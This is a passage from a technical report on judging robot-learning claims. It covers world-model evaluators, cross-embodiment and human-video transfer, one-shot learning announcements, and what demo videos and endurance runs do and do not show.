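A laboratory can correct for bias in a world model's evaluations by running some real trials from the same starting positions as the simulated ones. The number of real trials this saves depends on c, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes of individual attempts. A high correlation between real and simulated success rates across policies does not reveal c. With plenty of simulated rollouts, the number of real trials needed for a given precision falls by a fraction c². Suppose the real and predicted success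 rates are both 80%, and the two outcomes match in 80% of attempts. Then c is 0.375, and the world model reduces the number of real trials by only 14%. If the outcomes match in 95% of attempts, the reduction is 71%.

### Tasks the evaluator has not seen

A world model would be most useful for tasks that nobody has set up yet, but its errors there may be much larger. *Dream to Remember* used a world model trained on four sets of LIBERO tasks and tested it on a fifth. The researchers ran demonstrations of the new tasks through the model and trained policies on the video it generated. These policies succeeded 19.6% of the time, versus 74.9% for policies trained on the original demonstrations. On the four familiar sets, the two kinds of policy had success rates within a few percentage points of each other. This experiment tested the video as training data, but a world model that generates such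 misleading video would also misjudge policies if used to evaluate them.

A world model that is accurate on one new task also may not be accurate on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on two real jobs for a humanoid, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Which model was most accurate depended on the job, and on whether the researchers asked what kind of failure occurred or at which stage it occurred.

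Jeon and colleagues edited their starting photographs so that the robot appeared to be in a mine, a spacecraft or an operating theatre. The world model's scores for the policies still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. Nobody ran the policies on real robots in these settings, so the result shows only that the world model ranked the policies in much the same way when the surroundings changed, as would a model that ignored the surroundings.

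### Policies trained against the evaluator

Using an evaluator to choose between policies makes its scores less reliable. If twenty versions of a policy all succeed 70% of the time, and a laboratory tests each in 50 simulated rollouts and keeps the best, the winner will score about 82% on average through luck alone. More rollouts reduce the effect of luck but not the world model's own errors, so the winner will still tend to be a version whose success rate the model overestimates.

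Training a policy inside the world model that evaluates it makes this worse, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's flaws. *Dream to Remember* cites this risk as the reason for not training a policy inside its model on the LIBERO tasks, although the model was good enough to help a policy remember earlier tasks.

Training policies inside a world model can still be worthwhile despite this danger. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained policies inside WorldGym, with a vision-language model as the judge, and reports gains on real robots. Only the real trials could establish those gains, because a higher score inside WorldGym would have been weak evidence for policies trained to raise it. A laboratory that cannot run many real trials could at least use a different world model and judge for the final test from those used in training.

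### Judging an evaluator by the decisions it supports

Ma and colleagues argue that an evaluator's job is to preserve the properties of a real rollout that matter for decisions, and that realistic images are not enough. One way to make this precise is to measure what a laboratory loses by trusting the evaluator:

$$\text{loss}=\max_{\pi}S(\pi)-S(\hat\pi)$$

Here S is the real success rate and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the evaluator ranks first. In the invented example, the loss is eight points. In PrimeSim's test, the fine-tuned Wan model underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18 points, but if it had been used to choose among the top three policies, the loss would have been only three points.

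Different decisions therefore need different tests.

| Decision | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which version of a policy to keep | Real success rate of the version the evaluator chose, compared with the best one available |
| Whether the robot is ready for customers | Error in percentage points near the required success rate |
| What to fix next | Agreement with real trials on how and when the policy fails |
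| Whether a policy is safe to try on a robot | Share of real failures that the evaluator shows as successes |

The advantages of simpler visual measures are mainly practical. They require recorded video but no set of policies with known success rates, so a developer can calculate them every day during training. They also help locate faults, such as a cup that changes shape. Some of them also track the results people care about. Across the competition entries in WMBench, a measure of whether objects keep their appearance had a correlation of 0.88 with the human grades. However, part of that agreement is to be expected because the grading rewards convincing video.

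Other visual measures were negatively correlated with the grades. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a model can keep the background stable by generating a still image. Measures of pixel texture had a similar problem, which weakens the study's case for adding general videos of physical events to the training data. Ma and colleagues recommend adding them because doing so raised an average of seven measures, but nearly all of the gain came from texture stability, which had a correlation of −0.42 with the grades. When that measure is excluded, adding the videos slightly lowers the average, from 0.619 to 0.612.

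The most trustworthy visual measures test whether the video follows the robot's actions. When Li and colleagues replaced more and more of the actions with ones from other recordings, scores on their measure of changes between frames got worse, and so did the agreement with true success rates. A developer can run such a test without a robot, and a model that fails it is not worth trying as an evaluator. A model that passes may still be a poor evaluator, because its video can follow the arm's path exactly and still show the wrong thing happening to an object, such as a cup.

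Tests based on decisions also go out of date. An evaluator that ranked eight policies correctly in early 2026 has shown that it can detect how those eight fail. A newer policy may drop fewer cups but break some by putting them down too hard, and the evaluator's training data may contain no examples of cups breaking. A laboratory that relies on a world model therefore has to keep running some real trials on its newest policies, for which it has the least real data.

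## Testing transfer to new robots, tasks and places

Real trials can measure how well a policy works with a new cup, kitchen or robot, but readers can't interpret the score without knowing what data the policy was trained on. An arm that succeeds in 80% of attempts in a new kitchen may have learned from other robots' data, or its own data may already have covered fifty similar kitchens.

### What to keep out of training

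| What is new in the test | What the developer must leave out of training |
|---|---|
| Object | The cup and near copies of it, in recordings of any robot or person |
| Place | All footage of the room, including video of people in it |
| Task | Every demonstration of the task, by any robot or person |
| Robot | Every recording from that robot body or, in a weaker test, its recordings of the tested task |

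In a test of transfer between robots, the other robots' data must also contain the task, because otherwise there is no skill to transfer. A test of a completely new task requires that the task be absent from the data, so one score cannot establish both kinds of transfer.

*π0.5* (2025), which introduced Physical Intelligence's earlier policy, mainly tests transfer to new places. The researchers ran every experiment in homes absent from the training data, using mock homes for repeatable comparisons and three real homes for the final evaluation. They also varied the number of places in the training data, which is a good design because a policy trained in a few homes is the natural baseline for one trained in many.

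### Measuring transfer gain

The *transfer gain* is the success rate with the other data minus the success rate without it:

$$G=S(D_{\text{target}}+D_{\text{other}})-S(D_{\text{target}})$$

S is the success rate on the robot being tested, $D_{\text{target}}$ is that robot's own data, and $D_{\text{other}}$ comes from other robots or from people. Both policies need the same target data, starting network and amount of training. If G is negative, the other data lowered the success rate, which researchers call negative transfer.

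Suppose a company has 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots, and many of the recordings show a robot moving a cup. It has 100 hours from its new arm, none of them with cups. A policy trained on all the recordings puts a cup on a saucer in 40 of 50 attempts with the new arm. The company announces that the skill transferred zero-shot with 80% success.

The same network, trained only on the new arm's 100 hours, succeeds in 39 of 50 attempts. The new arm's own practice with bowls and glasses was apparently enough. The measured gain is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −14 to +18, so the trial gives no evidence that the other robots helped. If the baseline had succeeded in 5 of the 50 attempts, the same 80% would have meant a gain of 70 points.

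A baseline can also differ from the tested policy in too many ways to isolate the effect of transfer. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind fine-tuned a policy trained on one two-armed robot, ALOHA 2, to control a pair of Franka arms, where it averaged 63% success. It did about as well as a single-task policy on familiar tasks, or slightly better, and coped much better with changed objects and surroundings. But the two policies also differed in design and in pretraining on text and images, so the comparison cannot show how much of the robustness came from training on ALOHA. The Toyota comparison of pretrained and single-task policies has the same limit as evidence about transfer between robots.

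Equal training is harder to arrange than equal data. If both policies train for 100,000 steps and one spends half its steps on data from other robots, that policy gets only half as many steps on the target robot's data. Adding steps to compensate gives it more training overall.

### How data crosses from one body to another

A recording of a seven-jointed arm contains seven joint angles, a humanoid's contains many more, and a video of human hands contains none. Developers have four main ways to handle these differences, and they often combine them.

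The simplest is a shared action format. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) explains that most policies pad every robot's commands to a common length, but the third number may still control the elbow on one robot and the wrist on another. A format based on the gripper's movement through space gives the numbers a common meaning. *SPACE* (2026) uses this kind of format to train a Franka arm on 250 demonstrations from a UR5, an arm with different joints. In one test, which involves a cloth, all the demonstrations come from the UR5.

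Another option is to give each robot its own output module. A shared network processes the images and the instruction, and a small module turns the result into commands for one particular body. A new robot needs a new module trained on data from that robot, so this design cannot control a new body zero-shot.

Co-training with human video treats the person as one more robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tracked points on each hand and defined an imaginary gripper from the palm, middle finger and ring finger. They could not reliably tell how far a hand had closed around an object, so their policy learned from robot data alone when to close the gripper.

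Putting both kinds of data in one format does not guarantee that either helps the other. A network can easily tell a hand from a metal gripper, and *BATCH* (2026) warns that the network may learn separate behaviour for each.

The fourth method, latent actions, needs no hand tracking because software infers these actions directly from video of either a hand or a gripper.

### Latent actions in DreamDojo

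In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) used latent actions to train a video world model on 44,711 hours of first-person human video. Nearly all of the video came from a crowdsourced collection with no record of hand movements.

1. An encoder receives two consecutive frames, $f_t$ and $f_{t+1}$, and compresses the change between them into 32 numbers, the latent action $\hat a_t$.
2. A decoder receives the earlier frame and the 32 numbers, and tries to reconstruct the later frame. Training maximises

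$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(f_{t+1}\mid \hat a_t,f_t)\right]-\beta\,D_{KL}\left(q(\hat a_t\mid f_t,f_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\hat a_t)\right)$$

3. The encoder labels the human video with latent actions. A separate video model learns to predict the coming frames from the current frame and these labels.
4. The developers choose a robot, replace the layer that read latent actions with a new one for the robot's real commands, and train the whole model further on that robot's recordings.

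In step 2, the first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the code for carrying extra information. The decoder already receives the earlier frame, which shows the kitchen, so the 32 numbers are most useful if they describe what moved. But the objective doesn't distinguish a moving hand from a turning head or a passing cat. Gao and colleagues found that the codes still mostly captured the person's actions, and that similar codes matched similar movements by people and robots.

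They tested the method by post-training several versions on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid. Each version then predicted videos of GR-1 handling objects and making movements absent from those recordings. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios, which measure pixel accuracy in decibels. Higher is better.

| Pretraining on human video | Laboratory objects | Household objects |
|---|---|---|
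| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video without actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Video with latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Video with measured hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions achieved most of the improvement that measured movements did, without requiring gloves or a headset to record movement. The improvement was small, with latent actions reducing the squared pixel error by roughly 8% compared with no human video. The version without human video also had 50,000 fewer training steps, although its progress during post-training suggests that more steps would not have eliminated the difference. The comparison with action-free video is fairer because both versions had equal training. Latent actions improved on action-free video by 0.12 decibels on one test and 0.42 on the other.

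In a separate comparison on four tests, pretraining on 55 hours of video from the researchers' own laboratory gave between 68% and 77% of the total improvement, and the other 44,656 hours supplied the rest. The laboratory video may have had an advantage because it resembled the test scenes more closely. When the researchers edited the backgrounds to look like new places, twelve volunteers preferred the smaller DreamDojo model's physics to that of the model trained without human video in 62.5% of comparisons.

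Gao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between success rates at packing fruit in DreamDojo and on a real robot. They compared checkpoints of one policy over 20 scenes, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, and DreamDojo's success rates were often higher than the real robot's. They did not repeat the test with a model trained without human video. The result is evidence that DreamDojo can evaluate that policy, but not that human video helped it do so.

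Average pixel accuracy can also hide errors in small objects such as cups. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) measured hands and objects separately. They trained NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 on 300 to 30,000 hours of first-person video and checked how well each predicted shape overlapped the real one. Because of tracking errors, even a perfect prediction would get an overlap score of only about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

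When the model also received a drawing of the person's arm and hand positions, its score for hands quickly approached a limit of about 0.80. Its score for objects rose by only 0.09, to 0.53, with a hundredfold increase in data, and the fitted curve levelled off at 0.57. In one example, the model placed the hands almost exactly right, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout.

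Some of this learning transferred to a simulated humanoid. After all versions had trained on the humanoid's demonstrations, the researchers checked whether each generated clip led to the same verdict of success or failure as the simulator. Adding 30,000 hours of human video raised agreement from 67% to 71%. Adding the arm drawings and a training method that concentrates on moving objects raised it another 10 points, to 81%.

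### From one robot to another

Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that combined robot recordings from many laboratories, provided early evidence that pooling such data helps. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), studies from that period showed that varied robot data helped, but they rarely showed a robot doing a task that only another robot had practised.

Google DeepMind tested transfer between robots using a pair of Franka arms, the Apollo humanoid and ALOHA. Each robot attempted tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. The researchers compared policies trained on one robot's data with policies trained on all three robots' data, with and without a training method they call Motion Transfer. They alternated between the policies on the same robot.

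The single-robot policies did poorly, and the full method did significantly better on both completed tasks and partial progress. This comparison is strong evidence of transfer because it includes the baseline missing from the new-arm example. However, Google DeepMind describes Motion Transfer only in outline, so other laboratories would struggle to reproduce the result.

The gain depended on how much data the robot already had. The humanoid had the least and benefited most from the other robots' recordings, although Motion Transfer itself added less for the humanoid, perhaps because its body differs so much from the others. ALOHA had plenty of its own data, and merely adding the other robots' recordings helped it less.

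Two studies suggest that latent actions help less when the target robot has more data of its own. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), a Franka arm's success on tasks for which it had no demonstrations of its own rose from near zero to 48.6% when training included videos of other robots doing them. On tasks the arm had practised, the advantage shrank as its own demonstrations increased. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026) found no benefit from latent actions when the target robot had plenty of data.

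A transfer gain should therefore be reported with the amount of target data, since a large gain at 50 demonstrations could disappear at 500. In the simulated benchmark from *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026), policies pretrain on three source robots and then receive 50 demonstrations per task on each of three target robots, too few to cover the variety in the task. Repeating the test with several amounts of target data would be useful. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) studies whether a fixed budget should go to more varied recordings or to matching recordings of the same task by different robots.

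Pooling data from different robots can also make policies worse. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared policies trained on many walking robots with policies trained on one robot each. When the data contained many poor attempts, pooling helped several four-legged robots, but the two-legged Unitree H1 and G1 did much worse, and so did the robots on average. With expert data, pooled policies learned as well as single-robot ones. The dataset had few robots with two-legged bodies, so data from four-legged robots probably influenced the two-legged robots' training too much. Reporting only the average across robots could hide this kind of harm.

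### From people to robots

Kareer and colleagues ran the most informative test of human data on real robots. They fine-tuned π0.5 on robot recordings of related tasks, either alone or mixed equally with 3 to 5 hours of human video per task. The human video contained something the robot data lacked.

| Task | New to the robot data | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | Home | 32% | 71% |
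| Tidy a dresser | Home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | Task | 57% | 78% |

(The first two rows are success rates. The other two score how many objects or eggs the robot placed correctly.)

The egg result shows why the baseline matters. The robot-only policy could pick up eggs but put them in the two cartons more or less at random, which gets about half of them right. Adding human video raised the score by 21 points to 78%, so an announcement that gave only the 78% would have greatly overstated what the robot learned from the video.

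The main text gives percentages but not the number of attempts. If each policy had 20 attempts, the spice-rack gain would be hard to attribute to chance, but the dresser gain could still be luck. People had also recorded video in the same rooms, so the homes were new only to the robot. The test shows that a few hours of human video can prepare a robot for a particular home, but not that the robot can work in a home nobody has filmed.

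Human video helped only after broad robot pretraining. Policies with no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the usual variety, gained nothing from it. On the dresser task, human video did not help even at half the variety, and may have hurt. The largest gains came when pretraining also included other robot bodies. Robot data seems to be what makes human video useful, which counts against the idea that human video can replace it.

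On the table-clearing task, human video helped about as much as 400 demonstrations by another robot, a UR5. Neither helped as much as data from the target robot itself.

A larger experiment suggests that adding more human video brings diminishing gains. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data and the total amount of training fixed, and varied the pool of human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Human video always made up three quarters of the training samples, so training on the 1% pool repeated the same 18 hours many times. The study therefore measures the value of more varied human video, but can't show how much human video helps compared with none.

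The full pool reduced errors by 10% to 20% in predicting how far the wrist moves, depending on the model and robot. It did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or finger position. Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in tracking the hands hide such small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments once they touch an object. Human video may therefore help an arm reach the cup's handle without helping it grip.

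In simulated trials, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the world action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so the gains are only 13 and 14 successes, and either could be due to chance. Both models improved, which makes a real gain more likely, but the combined result is still not significant at the usual 5% level.

*XPACE* (2026) found that human data reduced errors in predicted actions by 10.0% for behaviours common in both the robot and the human data, and by 22.7% for behaviours that only the human data covered well. Behaviours that neither source contained showed no comparable benefit. Human video thus seems to extend a robot's abilities to things people have demonstrated, which is useful but much narrower than an ability to do anything new. The errors were measured on recorded data, so they do not show how many more tasks a robot would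 complete.

People also make movements that robots can't copy. *X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier methods of adding human demonstrations often did worse than training on robot data alone. Its method uses only the human actions that the robot could plausibly carry out, and improved on the robot-only baseline in all five tasks.

### Learning a task from one demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist AI and Skild AI each announced a model that can do a new task after a single demonstration, with no further training. In this approach, called in-context learning, the demonstration goes into the model's input, much as a worked example goes into a language model's prompt. TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day* describes an earlier robot that learned each of its thousand tasks from one demonstration, but the new claims are about general-purpose models and, in Skild's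 case, much longer tasks.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, after one demonstration of each. The demonstrations lasted 3 to 12 seconds and came from people using hand-held grippers or from the robot's own runs. When the company instead trained the model for ten steps on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%.

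Generalist says that it did not deliberately include these ten tasks in pretraining and that it chose its prompts without regard to the pretraining data, but it does not say that the tasks were absent from that data. The data came from homes, warehouses and factories, so it may well have included jars and wallets. Generalist describes such quick adaptation as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

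The post also gives no success rate without a demonstration. This baseline matters because a robot with a marker and an empty cup in front of it might well put the marker in the cup without being shown. Generalist reports that models trained briefly to put one block in a bowl sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour, so some of the model's behaviour does not come from the latest demonstration.

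Skild AI's *Introducing S1* includes a better baseline. The company trained two versions of its model on the same data with the same computing power, one given a video of the task and the other a written instruction. On tasks outside the training data, the video version succeeded at 66% of steps and the text version at 9%. The text version needed further training on about 380 demonstrations to match the video version, and with 2,000 it reached 86%.

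These success rates are for individual steps, not whole tasks. Whenever the robot failed a step, a person fixed the problem so that the robot could attempt the next one. A robot with one try at each step and a 66% chance of success would complete ten steps in a row only 1.6% of the time. S1's success rate on whole tasks could be much higher, because it often retries after a mistake and Skild's videos show it working through tasks of up to ten minutes. But the post doesn't give that rate or the number of attempts.

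Skild says that potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit were absent from training. It does not explain how it checked, or how similar a training task had to be to count as the same one. NVIDIA, whose computing systems Skild uses, says more cautiously that the pretraining data "often" does not cover a demonstrated task.

Skild's result is good evidence that its model gets more information from a video than from a written instruction. It is weaker evidence that the model learns new movements from the video. The model may already have been able to do most of the steps, and a ten-minute video also shows the order of dozens of steps, which a short instruction may leave out.

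### A test that would settle the matter

An outside group could choose thirty tasks after the company has fixed the model's weights. The company would search its training data for each task and publish the closest matches, so readers could judge how new the task was. The robot would attempt every task ten times under each of four conditions, in random order and from the same starting positions.

| What the model receives | What the comparison with the right demonstration reveals |
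|---|---|
| The right demonstration | – |
| No demonstration | Whether the scene alone gives the task away |
| Written instructions for every step | Whether the model needs to see the movements or only know the order |
| A demonstration of a different task | Whether the model follows what it sees or falls back on habit |

Some scenes should allow two tasks. For example, a table could hold a marker, a cup and a bowl, with one demonstration that puts the marker in the cup and another that puts it in the bowl. Without a demonstration, the model cannot average more than 50% across the two tasks, however skilled it is. If it does much better with a demonstration, it must be using the demonstration to identify the task.

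A robot might still pass that part by recognising the goal and using a movement it already knew. The test therefore also needs tasks with an unfamiliar movement, such as opening a container with an unusual latch that the organisers built. If the robot succeeded at these tasks after one demonstration but failed when given written instructions instead, that would be the strongest evidence that it had learned a physical skill from the demonstration.

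An attempt should count as a success only if the robot completes the whole task without human help. The design requires 1,200 attempts, which would take six robots about eleven days at the pace of Pantograph's trials. With 300 attempts per condition, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 12 points if attempts were independent, which is easily enough to check a gap like the 57 points that Skild reports. If every attempt took ten minutes, the test would need about 200 hours of robot time, excluding scene resets, so the organisers might use mostly short tasks and report the long ones separately.

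## From a demonstration to a working deployment

Few companies run a test of 1,200 attempts before they announce a new skill. Most release a video, so a customer has to guess from a few minutes of footage whether the robot could work an eight-hour shift. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any room is a lot harder for a robot than doing one backflip on a stage.

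### What a viewer cannot see

A person may be controlling the robot in a demonstration. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at the launch of the company's Cybercab, where Elon Musk said that "Optimus is not a canned video". According to Understanding AI, Tesla apparently had people controlling the robots remotely. Viewers sometimes look for signs of this in a robot's gestures. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* describes an Optimus that reached up as if to take off a headset and then fell over, which suggests that its operator had just taken one off. But a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure also touched its head during a livestream, and TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* did not take this as evidence of teleoperation. A log of every operator command would show whether a person was controlling the robot. Disconnecting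 the robot from the network is a less reliable test, because some autonomous policies run on a remote computer and would be cut off too.

Google DeepMind showed a robot lacing a shoe. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), gives the robot's success rates as 70% on the easy version of the task and 40% on the messy one. Viewers couldn't tell either rate from one successful video, which may have been the company's best take. Publishing the number of attempts, including the discarded ones, would fix this.

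Playback speed is easier to check. It varies in Skild AI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case, so Rivière and Denain could say only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person. A clock in the shot would have let them measure the robot's speed.

Prepared objects can make a task easier in ways viewers may overlook. A robot at Berkeley held planks in position for a simple IKEA shelf, but it handled only one type of plank, the final plank had purpose-built handles, and a person drove all the screws. To test furniture assembly, someone outside the laboratory could buy an ordinary kit and hand it over unopened.

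People may also do part of the work. In Figure's September 2026 video of a robot tidying a living room, staff scattered the objects and a person handed the robot its basket, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). This is a reasonable way to set up a test, but a robot alone in a house would have to fetch the basket itself. Resets during the task matter more. In Skild's test of one-shot learning, a person repaired every failed step. An uncut recording of the session, with a count of each time someone touched the robot or the objects, would show both kinds of help.

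Finally, the robot may have trained in the room where the company filmed it. Figure's earlier policy, Helix 02, could unload a dishwasher, but Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that it depended on data from the places where the robot would later work. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain infer that it had trained on those particular locks. Evaluators can test for this by taking the robot somewhere new and giving it unfamiliar objects.

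### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran such a test on Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, and Figure used one fixed version of the policy for each task in every home. The training data for the three tasks did not include the toys, towels and bedding used in the test. According to Infobae, the scoring rules were strict. In the tidying task, for example, the robot had to put all of 13 to 15 toys in the basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. A run failed if a person had to step in for safety.

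The robot succeeded in 56% of 420 attempts. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* (2026) reports success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. A policy trained on the same task data, but not pretrained on Figure's recordings of people, succeeded 9% of the time.

These are all company figures, but the rules exclude most of the problems above. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval around 56% would run from about 52% to 61%. It should be somewhat wider, because there were about 14 attempts per home on average. The result is good evidence that the policy can work in homes it was not trained in, but 56% is far below the 90% that this report's household trial requires.

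### Twenty steps in a row

Tidying probably had the lowest score because it has the most steps. Twenty independent steps at 95% succeed together only 36% of the time. For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each step needs a success rate of

$$p=0.9^{1/20}\approx 0.995$$

so failures have to fall from one step in 20 to about one in 190. Figure's toys follow the same pattern. With 14 toys, a 40% success rate for the whole run corresponds to about 94% per toy. A 90% success rate would require 99.3% per toy.

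A robot that notices its mistakes can do much better. In Figure's video the robot missed the last object, changed its angle and picked the object up on the second try. Let r be the probability that the robot notices a failed step and restores the scene well enough to try once more. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the success rate per step becomes

$$p'=p+(1-p)\,r\,p$$

| Failures the robot notices and undoes (r) | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
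|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| 94% | 99.5% | 90% |

With r at 80%, the job succeeds more than twice as often although the robot is no better at any single movement.

But the formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the robot also interrupts 10% of its successful steps and ruins a fifth of those. With r still at 80%, success over 20 steps falls from 79% to 53%. The AI company Anthropic measured a loss of this kind when it had general AI models supervise vision-language-action policies. Newer models were better at recognising which proposed actions would fail, but a policy with a supervisor still did worse than the same policy alone. The best supervisors closed most of the gap, and they helped on tasks that the policy could not do by itself.

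The calculation also assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. If the gripper slipped because the toy is wet, it will probably slip again. If only half of the second tries succeed, the 79% falls to 54%.

Dependence between steps can also raise the average success rate for whole jobs. Suppose that steps succeed 99% of the time in half of all homes and 91% in the other half. The average step still succeeds 95% of the time, but the average job succeeds 48% of the time instead of 36%, because the failures are concentrated in the difficult homes. In those homes, the robot would finish the job only 15% of the time.

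Long runs cause problems that tests of separate steps don't reveal. General robot models complete about 80% of single attempts at difficult tasks, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025), but over a long run they often get into states they cannot recover from. Hardware also limits how long a robot can work. An analyst quoted by Understanding AI says that Unitree's G1 humanoid can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes to cool down. The policy must also keep track of what it has already done, and Physical Intelligence's most recent model has a memory of at most 15 minutes.

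### Epoch AI's five stages

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on specific tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they took the robot that did it best, looked for evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and placed the task at one of five stages.

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
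3. Validated in lab: robots have most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in real settings, within a limited area or role.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

| Task | What the robot must do | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
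| Warehouse picking | Move items of varied weight and fragility with over 99% reliability | Production deployment |
| Laundry | Fold T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters well enough for an average person, at up to ten times the human time | Validated in lab |
| Cable insertion | Connect at least three types of cable inside a PC case, after which the computer must work | Significant limits in lab |
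| Furniture assembly | Build an IKEA piece absent from its training, in up to four times the human time | Early research stage |
| Cooking | Make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations | Early research stage |

Warehouse picking has reached production largely because warehouses can be arranged around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, works in an area without people and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the container.

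The verdicts depend heavily on how each task is defined. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. Rivière and Denain still placed cable insertion at the second stage, because no robot had attempted it inside a cramped PC case. If CATL's figures are right, a manager who only needs battery connectors plugged in could reasonably call the problem solved.

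Evidence from later in 2026 affects the rating for cooking most. Rivière and Denain gave cooking the lowest rating partly because no robot had tried to learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations. Skild's report that its S1 model cooked pancakes after a single video is a good reason to raise the rating to "significant limits in lab". It does not justify a higher rating, since pancakes need none of the chopping and peeling that the full task includes.

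For laundry, Figure's 62% on towels in unfamiliar homes adds to the evidence of transfer, but it covers only one item on the list and is too low to suggest that a household pilot is working. The same test affects Epoch's rating of bedroom tidying, also "validated in lab", because it provides some evidence that Figure's tidying transfers to new places, which Figure had not shown in February. The ratings for cables and furniture are ten months old, and a forecaster should look for newer results before relying on them.

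### Long runs by the companies themselves

Figure released an hour of uncut video of a humanoid handling packages when most companies were releasing short, edited clips. The robot took parcels from a conveyor belt, turned them so that the barcode faced down and sent them on. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports headline results of 4.05 seconds per package and about 95% of barcodes correctly placed. These two numbers seem to come from different versions of the policy. The version that placed 94.4% correctly took 4.31 seconds. A larger version took 4.05 seconds, but Figure reports only that its accuracy was above 92%. Even at 95% and 4.05 seconds, the robot would leave about 44 barcodes an hour facing the wrong way.

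Estimates of the robot's speed relative to a person also conflict. Rivière and Denain describe it as roughly four times slower than an average worker. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, later put human speed at about 3 seconds per package, which would mean the robot took only about a third longer.

Figure later streamed the same job live for more than 24 hours, with three humanoids taking turns and a fourth joining later. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* counts over 28,000 packages after a day, or about one every 3 seconds. Adcock reported "zero failures", but TechRadar's reporter, who watched part of the first eight hours, saw the robots mishandle a couple of packages, so Adcock seems not to count individual sorting errors as failures.

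The stream, which the public could watch, is strong evidence that the system can keep going. But because several robots shared the work, it does not show how long one robot can run without a fault. It also took place at Figure's headquarters, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, so it did not test the robots at a customer's site.

Dyna Robotics, a start-up that builds pairs of fixed arms, ran a similar endurance test in 2025. Its arms took a cloth napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, reports that the arms folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate. The company said nobody had to intervene. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the run as an internal test.

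With about five bad napkins in 850, the 95% interval for the success rate is 98.6% to 99.7%, which is far more precise than most published robot results. Folding napkins also suits a robot unusually well, because one badly folded napkin has no effect on the next.

Dyna's commercial work is better evidence that the robot is useful. Rivière and Denain report that at Monster Laundry it folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a quality acceptance rate of 99%, or about 2,000 rejected towels. They do not say who measured the acceptance rate or how often staff had to help, so these are best treated as company figures too. The technology site heise reports that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries. Folding identical towels had reached at least the pilot stage by February under Epoch's own definitions, even though laundry in general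 had not.

### What customers and visitors report

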